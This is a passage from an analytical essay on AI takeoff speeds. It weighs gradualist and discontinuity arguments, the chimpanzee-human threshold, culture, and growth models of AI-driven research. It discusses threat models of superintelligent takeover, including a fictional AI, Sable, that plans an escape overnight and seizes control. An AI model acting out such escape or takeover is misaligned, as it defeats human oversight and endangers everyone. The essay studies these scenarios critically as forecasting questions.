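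Yudkowsky disagreed that a worse version of a technology would have only a slightly smaller impact. Nobody, he said, released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and carried 10% of its transactions. He also expected regulation to keep useful AI from showing up in the growth figures. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour changes little, he argued, when companies can already design one in a day and spend the rest of the time getting permission to sell it. His main forecast was growth of about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. Christiano answered that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment, and he thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build them.

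This exchange shows a limit of the test, because if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, takeoff will count as fast even if AI improves smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes a related objection, that AI might develop slowly but have little effect on the economy until it is almost transformative. A reply in the comments works through a simple case in which AI can do anything people can, so world output is human output plus AI output.

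Let human output stay at 100 and let AI output multiply by k every year. World output is about to double within a year once AI output reaches

100 ÷ (k − 2)

If k is 3, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is 100 and world output is 200. Four years earlier AI output was only about 1, so world output has nearly doubled in four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Takeoff therefore barely counts as slow by Christiano's definition. If k is 5, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 33. World output has then risen by a third in four years, so takeoff counts as fast.

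AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases and never jumps. The test therefore measures how fast AI's share of the economy grows. A gradualist about metrics could lose a bet on it without being wrong about jumps, and the test can't serve as evidence for smoothness.

Christiano chose the four-to-one ratio roughly so that a fast takeoff would break every historical precedent. A commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents for the ratio in one dataset, each from around the time of the agricultural revolution and over a far longer period. Christiano admitted he was wrong, though he distrusted such old figures. His probabilities are less extreme than his reputation suggests, at about 30% for a fast takeoff by his own definition and 10% to 20% for the wilder kind of world Yudkowsky imagines.

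Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect something slower still in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will matter little. They argue that after an AI method has been invented and built into products, people and organisations need decades to make the changes required to use those products well. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them.

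Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that institutions will slow AI's economic effects. Yudkowsky expects this to last only until an AI is capable enough to get around those institutions, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same friction to keep acting on very capable systems. Since their claim is about effects, a sudden rise in benchmark scores wouldn't refute it, and a steady rise would do little to support it. They also expect more gradual change than Christiano, whose "slow takeoff" would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.

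### A skeleton in Alice's house

Shah argued for gradualism from a base rate, without relying on a theory of crowds. He said that if one technology in 20 has had some dramatic property, such as an immediate large impact on the world, then a new technology should be given a 5% chance of having it before anything specific is known about that technology. He started from about 5% for AI and saw no detail that should move him far from it.

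Shah's illustration was a random sentence generator that produces the claim "Alice has a fake skeleton hidden inside her home", about a real person in the United States. Nobody has investigated Alice, but it is still right to give the claim less than 10%, and to bet at ten to one against people who know no more. If she turns out to love Halloween, the probability should rise modestly. If she runs a haunted house every year, it should rise a lot. Shah's point is that, although studying Alice herself might be a better way to learn about her, her neighbors are the only evidence available until someone does.

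Strong evidence can raise a 5% starting probability a long way. Reaching 50% takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if AI will have the property as if it won't, and reaching 90% takes evidence that is 171 times as likely. That is a demanding standard but not an absurd one, and a visit to Alice's house would meet it. But the 5% was an assumption, and it depends on what counts as a technology and as a dramatic property.

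AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* went looking for such evidence. It takes the arguments for a jump at AGI one by one and asks whether any of them should raise the estimate above the very low rate for technologies in general. Several fail for much the same reason:

| Argument for a jump | Reply | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence may need only one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps |
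| A developer can copy the first AGI many times at once | All software is cheap to copy, and each copy replaces a slightly worse program | A large jump from some other source, which copying could amplify |
| An AI that matches people at every part of a job will far exceed them at some parts | This should happen whenever one process replaces another, and people can often use a machine's strengths earlier | A pattern of such jumps in other technologies |
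| AI gains enormous value when it overtakes people | People differ widely in skill, and the machine's advantage varies by task | Evidence that the human range is very narrow on some important ability |

In each case, the feature that was supposed to make AGI special is common among technologies that didn't jump. This is a good way to argue, and it is what Christiano demanded. But it treats each feature as either present or absent, so it is weaker against someone who says that AGI has one of them to an unprecedented degree, or combines several that have never occurred together.

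Christiano thought the gap between chimpanzees and humans was the best argument for fast takeoff. He and AI Impacts both replied to it that evolution had not been selecting for science or industry, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness. AI Impacts called the matter an open question. In its accompanying post, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the writer asked readers for missing arguments, suspecting that something had been overlooked because many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden takeoff a substantial probability.

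### Why a first version should be weak

Bensinger asked what could make the default true. He agreed that the first AGI will be poor compared with later ones. But gradualism also requires it to be unimpressive compared with the AI that came before it, and he couldn't see what physical mechanism would guarantee that, since "impact" isn't a concept in physics. He thought the first telescope and the first steam engine were almost no help in estimating how powerful a first AGI would be, just as they wouldn't have helped somebody in 1800 estimate the power of a bomb based on unknown physics.

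Ngo replied that historical cases are evidence about people as well as physics. They suggest that large leaps of insight are rare, so if there is a path to AGI without one, that path is more likely. They also suggest that people overestimate how much new technologies differ from old ones. This did not persuade Bensinger, because neither point is enough to calculate the yield of a bomb.

AI Impacts has a better answer, although its mechanism is economic and Bensinger asked for a physical one. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets traveled faster than 500 meters a second, and the best guns managed only 100, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much per gun to pass 500. Bullet speed would then jump, but the new gun would also cost almost a hundred times as much, so the buyer's value for money would hardly change. By that measure first versions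 are weak, because somebody builds them as soon as they are barely worth building.

AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons are at least consistent with it, since they were a huge jump in explosive power per weight but not obviously in destruction per dollar. A related argument deals with features that start out large, such as the 40-foot width of the first airplane, which engineers didn't reach gradually from the width of an albatross. AI Impacts argues that such features are mostly unimportant, because if people cared about one, they would already have been pursuing the same goal by other means, and the new device would only add to a longer trend.

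The gun makers can keep spending until they reach the line only because they know where it is. Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows which idea AGI requires, so nobody can bid up its cost beforehand, and the first group to find it may get a lot for very little money. Also, even a weapon that does the usual amount of damage per dollar can destroy a city in one morning.

### The search for another Steve Jobs

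Besides Jobs's failed search for a successor, Yudkowsky gave other evidence against gradualism about people. A successful founder had told him that he would pay $100 million for somebody who could do 80% of what the founder did. Yudkowsky also said he had once been a gradualist about people himself. He had spent years writing essays on rationality because he believed there must be many young people nearly like him who needed only the right hints, and he considered this plan largely a failure. Given such gaps between people, he saw no reason to expect a leading AI project to have close rivals.

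Ngo asked for a source on Jobs's search, and the source turned out to be Yudkowsky's memory of a conversation. Ngo also noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy under Tim Cook. Christiano questioned the comparison, since his simple rule allows people to vary greatly even if technologies improve gradually.

Shulman's answer, to look at the data, was the most useful. Measures of ability tend to follow a normal or log-normal distribution, sometimes with a fatter tail. Height has such a tail because rare hormonal conditions produce more giants than the middle of the curve would predict. Markets then amplify the differences. Big companies hire the best managers because a good decision is worth more there, and a top musician can now sell to the whole world. Wealth and hard-won experience also compound over a lifetime. Jobs ranked high in this distribution, and Yudkowsky had picked him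 for that reason.

People who are extreme on several traits at once are even rarer. If a job needs somebody in the top 1% on each of four unrelated traits, only one person in 100 million qualifies, or about 80 in a world of eight billion. If it needs the top 0.1% on each, only one in a trillion qualifies, so probably nobody does. Real traits often go together, so somewhat more people would qualify, but Shulman is still right that one shouldn't expect to find a near-copy of an extreme person. Karnofsky added that people who enter a field early often keep an advantage over more talented people who arrive later.

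Anyone could have used figures on income and ability to predict trouble before Jobs began his search. Shulman used the equivalent figures for technology in the same way. They suggest that leaders are typically months to a few years ahead of followers, and that a few firms, often with one clearly dominant, take most of the market. He had long argued with Hanson about this, because Hanson expected AI firms to be more evenly matched than firms usually are.

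Yudkowsky's example refutes a gradualism that expects near neighbors in every case. It is a weaker objection to Shulman's version, which expects gaps of whatever size the relevant data show. But a lead of a few months is reassuring only if AI changes little in that time, so how much a gap between projects matters depends on the speed of progress.

### How the view does on the four tests

Gradualism does best when forecasting rules are tested on whether they avoid justifying predictions of jumps that never happened. A forecaster using it would have rejected the claims of nearly every startup that promised to transform its industry, and uneventful years are consistent with it. Gradualism also needs no exception for AGI.

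Someone outside the debate could apply the crowded-field principle in advance only after choosing a metric, a boundary for the field and a level of spending that counts as crowded, and its defenders haven't agreed on these. For a forecaster in 1940, the principle wrongly rules out a jump if the field is explosives, which was old and busy, but allows one if the field is nuclear weapons, which was new and almost empty. If the metric is destruction per dollar, there might be no jump at all. All three choices are reasonable, and the forecaster would have needed to know which to make. Christiano treated nuclear weapons as an exception because the arguments for a jump there were very strong. That is sensible, but it means that knowledge of the particular technology can override the size of the field.

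The remaining test is whether there is independent evidence that AGI falls under the rule. The AI industry is large, but this helps only if AGI comes from the work most of the industry is doing. Christiano believes it will, because he sees future AI as an improved version of present AI. That belief is about how intelligence works, so the history of batteries and airplanes can't establish it.

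## The view that AGI must be forecast from how intelligence works

Yudkowsky would agree that we can't learn how intelligence works from batteries and airplanes, and he concludes that AGI forecasters should mostly leave them out of their forecasts. In the log by Christiano and colleagues, he used Steve Jobs as an example against gradualism, but he didn't intend Jobs as a model for AI. Just afterward, he said he had always expected AGI to be mostly its own kind of thing, with little resemblance to people or to the business of building airplanes. He doesn't rely much on base rates either.

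### Surface analogies and deep causes

In blog posts from 2008, the year he debated Hanson, Yudkowsky distinguished surface analogies from deep causes. He argued that a lesson from one case carries over to another when the same causes operate in both, but not when the cases merely resemble each other. He criticized, for example, the hope that an artificial neural network would be intelligent because it was parallel, densely connected and complicated, like a brain.

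This distinction lets Yudkowsky forecast batteries the way everyone else does. Batteries have many parts, and their price should keep falling as long as many engineers keep making small improvements to them. He doesn't expect the same smooth curve for AGI because he thinks it needs large insights that nobody has had yet. When Christiano asked whether GPT-3 plus five person-years of engineering could "foom" (improve itself at a runaway pace), Yudkowsky answered that five person-years would be enough even starting from an empty file, given a textbook from the future, and that anyone who had the textbook would throw GPT-3 away. On this view, present AI falls short of AGI mainly for lack of knowledge, and charts of past progress don't show how much knowledge is missing.

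The distinction is sound, but it helps only a forecaster who has found the right deep causes. Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, points out that Yudkowsky was highly skeptical of neural networks for years, as most AI researchers then were, and that he has since admitted the mistake. She also recalls his prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein; in her view, it has spent plenty of time there. These misses don't refute the method, but they do suggest that forecasts from a theory of intelligence need wide error bars, as forecasts from trends do.

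### A bomb foretold in 1800

Bensinger's argument needs less theory. He imagined an alien announcing in 1800 that totally new physics would someday let people build bombs able to destroy a city, and asked how likely it was that the first such bomb would also ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. He thought nobody in 1800 could justify a very low figure, because the size of the explosion depends on the physics, and the history of boats and buildings is almost no help in predicting that. The bomb didn't destroy the Earth, and he allowed that somebody in 1800 might have had grounds to suspect it wouldn't, but not to be confident.

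Bensinger reasoned in the same way about who would build the bomb. A mad scientist building a city-destroying weapon in a basement sounds absurd, but he thought this was almost entirely because of the weapon, not the basement. Physics made the real bomb a huge project that needed rare materials and many scientists. Had the physics been different, one person might have built it in secret, much as Andrew Wiles spent seven years secretly proving Fermat's Last Theorem. So Bensinger couldn't see how the efficiency of the AI industry alone could bring the probability of AGI from an obscure corner of the field down to 5%, since even a perfectly efficient industry can't know undiscovered facts. He said a detailed roadmap to AGI would be a different matter, and that he would no longer be confused by the argument if Christiano had good reason to think the field's current path led to AGI.

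He didn't deny that most of history favors gradualists. He compared it to a well-designed game, in which players gain power level by level instead of finding cheat codes that make them gods. But he thought that somebody who knows only that general intelligence has taken over the world once, and that coffee never has, should find a takeover by AI far less crazy than a takeover by a coffee startup.

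Shah would still have started in 1800 at about 5%, his assumed base rate for technologies with a dramatic property, and then moved away from it on learning that the physics was entirely new. He noted that nobody expected anything special when ordinary bombs first became big enough to demolish a football stadium. The two men therefore agreed that if AGI depends on something comparable to new physics, the history of technology is a poor guide to it. Shah guessed that AGI doesn't depend on anything like that, and was more confident of this if AGI arrives soon.

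Bensinger also compared AGI to a bookshop. A customer looking for a particular book there shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books, because the customer already knows what kind of shop it is. Similarly, he thought, the base rate at which technologies take over the world hardly matters once one knows that the technology is something like "inventing a new human". But the customer can read the sign over the door and ask how often other bookshops have the book. Shah doubted that the AI industry had put up such a sign, and there are no earlier inventions of a new human from which to calculate a better base rate.

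### What the Sun proved

Bensinger's evidence about AGI was the human brain, which already exists. He suggested that the equivalent for the bomb would be a weapon that uses processes like those in the Sun. Shah didn't know whether people in 1800 could have told that the Sun isn't an ordinary fire, but he agreed that if they could, they should have given a probability above 5%.

In 1800 they couldn't. Nobody measured the Sun's output well until the 1830s, and the conservation of energy became established physics only in the decades after that. Once physicists had both, the calculation was short. The Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. A kilogram of coal releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules when it burns. A Sun made of coal would therefore last

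(2 × 10³⁰ × 3 × 10⁷) ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ seconds

which is about 5,000 years. Even this is generous, because it assumes free oxygen from outside. If the oxygen has to be part of the Sun's mass, the figure drops below 2,000 years. Other chemical fuels don't change the picture much.

Physicists then turned to gravity, which could keep a slowly shrinking Sun shining for some 20 or 30 million years. Many geologists believed the rocks had taken hundreds of millions of years to form. If the Sun had shone at its present brightness for 300 million years, each kilogram must have supplied about 60,000 times as much energy as a kilogram of coal. The geologists were right about the long timescale, and the missing energy source was nuclear fusion.

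This case shows the principle "new mechanism, so set the trend aside" at its best. The effect plainly existed, physicists could calculate the most that any known source could deliver, and the shortfall was too large to be measurement error. Someone who accepted the geologists' dates could have concluded that the trend in gunpowder did not limit how powerful a bomb might one day be.

An existence proof can justify setting a trend aside without showing what will replace it. The same calculation didn't show when people could use the new source, or whether they ever could. The Sun shines so brightly only because it is enormous. Per kilogram, a resting person gives off several thousand times as much heat. The Sun's main reaction is far too slow for a weapon, and the first atomic bombs split heavy atoms instead.

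### Does the brain prove as much?

The matching argument for AGI would start from the fact that human brains do science. It would then need to identify a limit that keeps present AI from doing science, however far developers scale it up. Nobody has identified such a limit, and there is no figure for neural networks comparable to joules per kilogram.

A person has heard or read perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while developers train large language models on trillions. The brain also runs on about 20 watts. This is good evidence that much more efficient ways to learn exist. But it isn't evidence that a less efficient way can't produce the same abilities, since an airliner uses vastly more energy than a goose and both can cross an ocean. Shah saw no reason to think that the brain differed in kind from an ordinary neural network. He also thought that the phrase "processes like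 those in the human brain", like the alien's mention of the Sun, leads listeners to assign a higher probability because it suggests that those processes are unknown.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain learns, expects a small team to go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. He doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence. He thinks the jump would come from a different kind of AI, built on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

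Byrnes's existence proof is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks it is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and evolution changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain. Byrnes guesses that once a system with this kind of algorithm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast AI progress, which by his reading allows millions of person-years for a similar advance.

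Byrnes answers Christiano's demand more clearly than Yudkowsky did in 2021. In his view, batteries and language models can both stay on trend because he expects the jump to come from a different technology. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. His examples of exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

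A critic who expects a takeoff lasting from six months to a few years replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that language models have a simple core too. A 30-page guide could explain most of it, but researchers still needed many years to get from there to current systems. The critic added that developers could probably combine a new kind of AI with language models, which would make the transition smoother. The point about simple cores seems right, because people may need years to find out which version of a simple idea works. A defender of Byrnes can answer that neuroscientists have already published a huge number of papers on the brain's details, so whoever found the core algorithm could quickly add the rest. That is possible, though the same papers haven't yet led anyone to the core algorithm.

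Byrnes's forecast is also hard to test against the progress of language models. In a June 2026 note on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he regretted having used the word "plateau". He pointed out that each version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before it, but chess programs aren't going to take over the world. Similarly, language models may keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This can count as a rule stated in advance only if he names those other things. One test he has offered is to found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. A language model that did that would be strong evidence against his forecast.

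### From chimpanzees to humans

The strongest evidence for sudden general intelligence is that it seems to have happened once, in human evolution. A rhesus monkey has about 6 billion neurons, a chimpanzee something like 28 billion, and a human about 86 billion. The increase from monkey to chimpanzee is a little over fourfold, and from chimpanzee to human a little over threefold. Alexander remarks in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the earlier step was pretty boring, while the later one led to mathematics, nuclear bombs and spaceships. Humans have close to the number of neurons one would expect in an enlarged primate brain, so the jump appears only in what humans went on to do.

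Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress how similar the two brains are. Humans have more developed frontal regions and some different wiring, but no special module for engineering. The main visible difference is size, and our ancestors' brains grew gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares think that at some point the brain crossed a threshold, beyond which slightly more of the same thing produced a very different result.

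Their model for this is nuclear fission. Suppose a lump of uranium starts with 1,000 neutrons, and each leads on average to 0.99 neutrons in the next generation. After 1,000 generations, practically none are left. If the average is 1.01 instead, there are about 21 million, even though the physics of each collision is the same.

This is a different argument from the one about new mechanisms, though Yudkowsky and his allies use both. If humans are enlarged apes with minor upgrades, evolution reached general intelligence mostly by scaling up what it already had. That makes it more plausible that AI developers could do the same, which counts against Yudkowsky's claim that large insights are missing. But it also undermines Shah's reason for calm, because even if AGI is regular AI scaled up, its abilities might change suddenly while its size grows smoothly.

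A threshold can be predicted in advance. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942, they took measurements after adding each batch of material and predicted when the chain reaction would begin to sustain itself. They could do this because they knew what to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows what to measure for intelligence. The next threefold or fourfold increase in model size might be enough to produce AGI, they write, or it might take a new architecture and another decade of science.

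Their own figures show that forecasters can conclude little from size alone. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or about five fourfold enlargements. AI didn't take over the world after any of them, so a forecaster who had expected a jump at each enlargement would have been wrong five times. This doesn't refute the threshold argument, because parameters aren't neurons.

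### Brains or culture

In the log by Christiano and colleagues, Tallinn summarizes another reading of the same evidence. Those he calls "catastrophists" think that evolution stumbled on the core of general reasoning, and that our ancestors then went from classifying bananas to building spaceships. Gradualists think that human brains merely became good enough for culture to accumulate, and that this accumulated culture made it possible to build spaceships.

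A little arithmetic shows why culture could have such a large effect. Suppose each generation learns a fraction r of what its parents knew and discovers an amount a for itself. The total stock of knowledge then settles at

a ÷ (1 − r)

If the young learn half of what their parents knew, a species' stock of knowledge levels off at twice what one generation can discover. At 90% it levels off at ten times that amount, and at 99% at a hundred times. If nothing is lost, it grows without limit. A species that becomes slightly better at teaching and learning can therefore accumulate far more knowledge, even if no individual has become much cleverer. This fits the timing of human history. Our species is around 300,000 years old and took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, so people went from starting to farm to landing on the Moon with much the same brains.

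On this reading, we shouldn't expect AI to repeat the human jump, because developers have already given it the accumulated culture by training it on human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They write that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start, but they suspect long-term memory might be one, since present AI is weak at it. Tallinn suggested arguing instead about how long culture will matter to AGI. AGI might soon work directly from physics and have little use for human culture, or it might depend on human institutions for at least a decade.

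AI Impacts lists as an open question how much of humanity's success over other apes came from cleverer individuals and how much from sharing innovations. The long delay before humans began farming suggests that sharing innovations mattered more. But chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to do science, so better brains must have contributed too, even if only by letting people learn so much from each other.

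### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano saw only a difference of degree between chimpanzees and humans. His best guess was that humans were clever enough to transform the world over a few hundred thousand years, which is roughly how long evolution needs to improve a species' thinking noticeably. A smarter successor would have overtaken us if we had been much slower, and a less intelligent ancestor would have taken over instead if it could have done so in the same time. Some species had to be the first to reach this level, and its descendants would naturally see something special in the step that produced them. He was less sure of this account for evolution than for AI, because natural selection wasn't selecting for the ability to transform the world.

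His main reply builds on this last point. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with science or building technology, so it may have missed a simple change that would have made them much better at both. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has never set up a sales department. When it does, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that cares about profit wouldn't miss so large a gain, and Christiano thinks AI developers won't either, because they are trying to make AI useful.

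Yudkowsky accepted that selecting for generality should change the shape of the curve. But he thought chimpanzees were nearly useless because they weren't general, and that humans had become general almost by accident. Evolution had selected human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, and those brains turned out to be good enough to build a nuclear plant. He granted that developers were already aiming for generality with systems like GPT-3, but said they had produced a weirdly shallow form of it, which covered many domains with less depth than a chimpanzee has. He didn't think anyone could infer from this that an AI with most of the depth of human intelligence, and a modest share of its impact, would come first.

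Alexander came away giving the chimpanzee comparison little weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticized Christiano's reply at length, but Ngo, who wrote it, ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. That small update seems about right. Christiano's reply works well for abilities that developers measure and try to improve, because they will find most of the easy gains early, but it works less well for abilities that nobody is testing. Developers train language models largely to predict text, and they could miss some general skill for years, as evolution did.

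The timing of human evolution is no better a guide. About 7 million years separate humans from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. Alexander scales this to the history of AI since 1955, in an exercise he calls very forced, and finds that AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. But nobody has given a reason why the two histories should be proportional.

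### Does the case for danger need a jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will "probably" cross a critical threshold and take off. They add that this doesn't matter much for their book's main claim, that artificial superintelligence built by anyone would kill everyone. That claim only requires AI to keep improving until it surpasses humanity, quickly or slowly. They treat the chance of a threshold mostly as a reason to act early, and write that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to do the rest.

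If this is right, their warning about superintelligence would hold even if no one met Christiano's demand. Collier doesn't believe it. The book says humanity will have only one try at making a superintelligence safe, and she takes this to assume that earlier AI will be too different to learn from. In *More Was Possible*, she also complains that fast takeoff gets only two sentences in the introduction, although the authors' certainty of doom depends on it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

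Max Harms, who works at MIRI, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers would have only one chance to deflect it, because a miss would kill everyone whether or not the problem was familiar, but they could still have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft. Similarly, work on present AI may be relevant to superintelligence but not enough to make it safe. Harms adds that the story in the middle of the book features an AI that can't improve itself much before it defeats humanity, so that the argument doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement.

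Collier replied in the comments that she had used too extreme a term, but that the story still needed a sharp break. Its AI, Sable, thinks for sixteen hours overnight, forms a workable plan to escape, and takes over the world within months. Another commenter answered that Sable's abilities come from three technical advances arriving together in one large training run, and that there were probably about three advances of that size between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The commenter added that Sable's thoughts about escape weren't new either, but admitted that the story was probably somewhat less continuous than reality would be.

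Harms is right that even smooth progress has to include a first AI able to take over the world. But how much its developers know by then depends on how similar the previous AI was and how long they had to study it. Continuous progress therefore leaves the danger in place but makes it harder to be certain of disaster. Collier similarly allows in her reply that the argument may be plausible without a jump. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all such work will prove insufficient. A jump would be one good reason for that confidence, so Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, would have to give up some of their confidence if they gave up the jump.

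### Karnofsky's startups

Karnofsky had a more general worry about forecasts based on how a subject works. He said that if he gave the kind of jump Yudkowsky and Bensinger described a probability above 5%, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for a "kajillion" startups that say they are about to revolutionize their industries. Their stories are plausible too, and whether they come true also depends on facts about some physical domain. The only reason he could give for treating AGI separately was that general intelligence is "different".

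Probability theory supports his argument. If 100 independent startups each had a 5% chance of delivering what they promised, about five should succeed. The chance that none would is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Someone who has watched 100 such promises fail therefore has good reason to think 5% was too high.

The best answer starts from Bensinger's point about the basement and splits the forecast into the chance that the technology will ever have the promised effect and the chance that the effect will be sudden if it occurs. Suppose a typical startup has a 2% chance of being right about the effect, and one in five real effects is sudden. The chance of a sudden revolution is then 0.4%, and a hundred failures in a row are no surprise. Nearly everyone in this debate already accepts that AGI would transform the world, so the same one-in-five chance of suddenness gives a result close to 20% for AGI. The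 record of failed startups is mostly evidence about whether promised effects are real, which isn't in dispute for AGI. Karnofsky himself made a similar distinction, saying that he had good reasons to think AI might take over the world that didn't apply to other technologies.

This meets his objection, but the result depends entirely on the one in five, which is only an assumption. Estimating it means finding what share of the technologies that turned out to be important arrived suddenly. That requires looking at the history of technology, so it brings back the base rates that Bensinger wanted to exclude. If Shah's one in 20 is closer to the truth, the chance of a sudden jump to AGI is about 5% before anyone considers how AGI works.

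The human brain can raise that estimate, but only modestly, because other inventions have also had natural models. Birds showed that heavy things can fly. The Sun shows that fusion releases enormous energy, yet no company sells electricity from fusion. Certain bacteria make nitrogen compounds at ordinary temperatures, while most fertilizer factories still need great heat and pressure. These natural examples showed what was possible, but engineers still progressed slowly or have yet to succeed. Only the brain comes with evidence that the effect first appeared quickly, and Christiano's reply about what evolution was selecting for considerably weakens that evidence.

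The argument from how intelligence works can therefore justify a much higher probability than a startup's pitch deserves, but not near certainty, unless somebody finds the equivalent of the coal calculation for present AI. Bensinger had asked for less than near certainty. He said he could understand a critic who gave Yudkowsky's kind of world 25% and objected only to 90%. Christiano's own figure for a fast takeoff is not far from 25%.

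## The view that AI research done by AI changes the trend

A third answer to Christiano's demand doesn't depend on anyone discovering a hidden core of intelligence. On this view, a forecaster may extend a trend only while the process that produces it stays the same. People did the research that made batteries cheaper between 2010 and 2025, and will presumably do most of it for the next few years, so the old rate is a fair guide. Unlike batteries, AI already does some of the work of improving itself. If it comes to do most of that work, the rate at which people used to improve AI may not be a useful guide to later progress.

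Christiano agrees with much of this, since he also expects AI to speed up AI research. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly that would happen.

### Moore's law with faster engineers

The idea predates the 2021 debate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer became as powerful as a billion human brains. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky objected that chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should mean faster improvement. Kurzweil then seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got smarter, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

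Yudkowsky offered a deliberately naive calculation instead. Suppose that human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and that the researchers then run on computers themselves. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes 9 months, and the one after that 4.5:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

Computing speed would become infinite after three years. He believed the direction of this result but not the figure. He offered an extreme case to anyone who still preferred the old trend. Minds running a million times faster than ours would experience as much time in about 21 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing, so it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

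Economists make a similar point about policy, which they call the Lucas critique. While the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down, economists observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the pattern shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasters should therefore model the things that stay fixed when policy changes, such as people's preferences and technology. By the same reasoning, Moore's law describes what human researchers achieved, and it may not hold if AI does the research.

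Hanson distrusted this kind of reasoning. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better by remembering when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips in detail, and he thought the future of AI should be forecast the same way. He counted four great accelerations so far (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and projected a fifth from their statistics. He argued that anyone can invent abstractions such as "difficulty" and "knowledge", so they should first prove useful on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that past cases are a good guide only when the new case is about as similar to them as they are to one another. He also complained that everyone who used Hanson's method picked a different set of past cases, but he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

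Hanson's worry is reasonable, because the principle is too loose. No process stays entirely the same, so a forecaster who could abandon a trend whenever something about the process changed could abandon any trend at any time. Battery makers, for example, have changed their chemistry and enlarged their factories, yet the price has stayed near its trend. The principle needs to specify which changes matter and how much, which requires a model.

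### Research that speeds itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can be written as

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. For AI, they take A to be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

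The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

If people do all the research, a constant growth rate in efficiency requires ever more effort. On a steady path, efficiency (A) grows λ/β times as fast as research effort (R). Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research, and a forecaster can estimate it from past growth in both. So people can now at least try to measure the abstractions that Hanson objected to.

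If AI does the research, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When λ is 1, successive doublings take longer if β is above 1 and less time if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes, relative to the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.32 times as long |
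| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 3 years |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 years |
| Ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 47 years |

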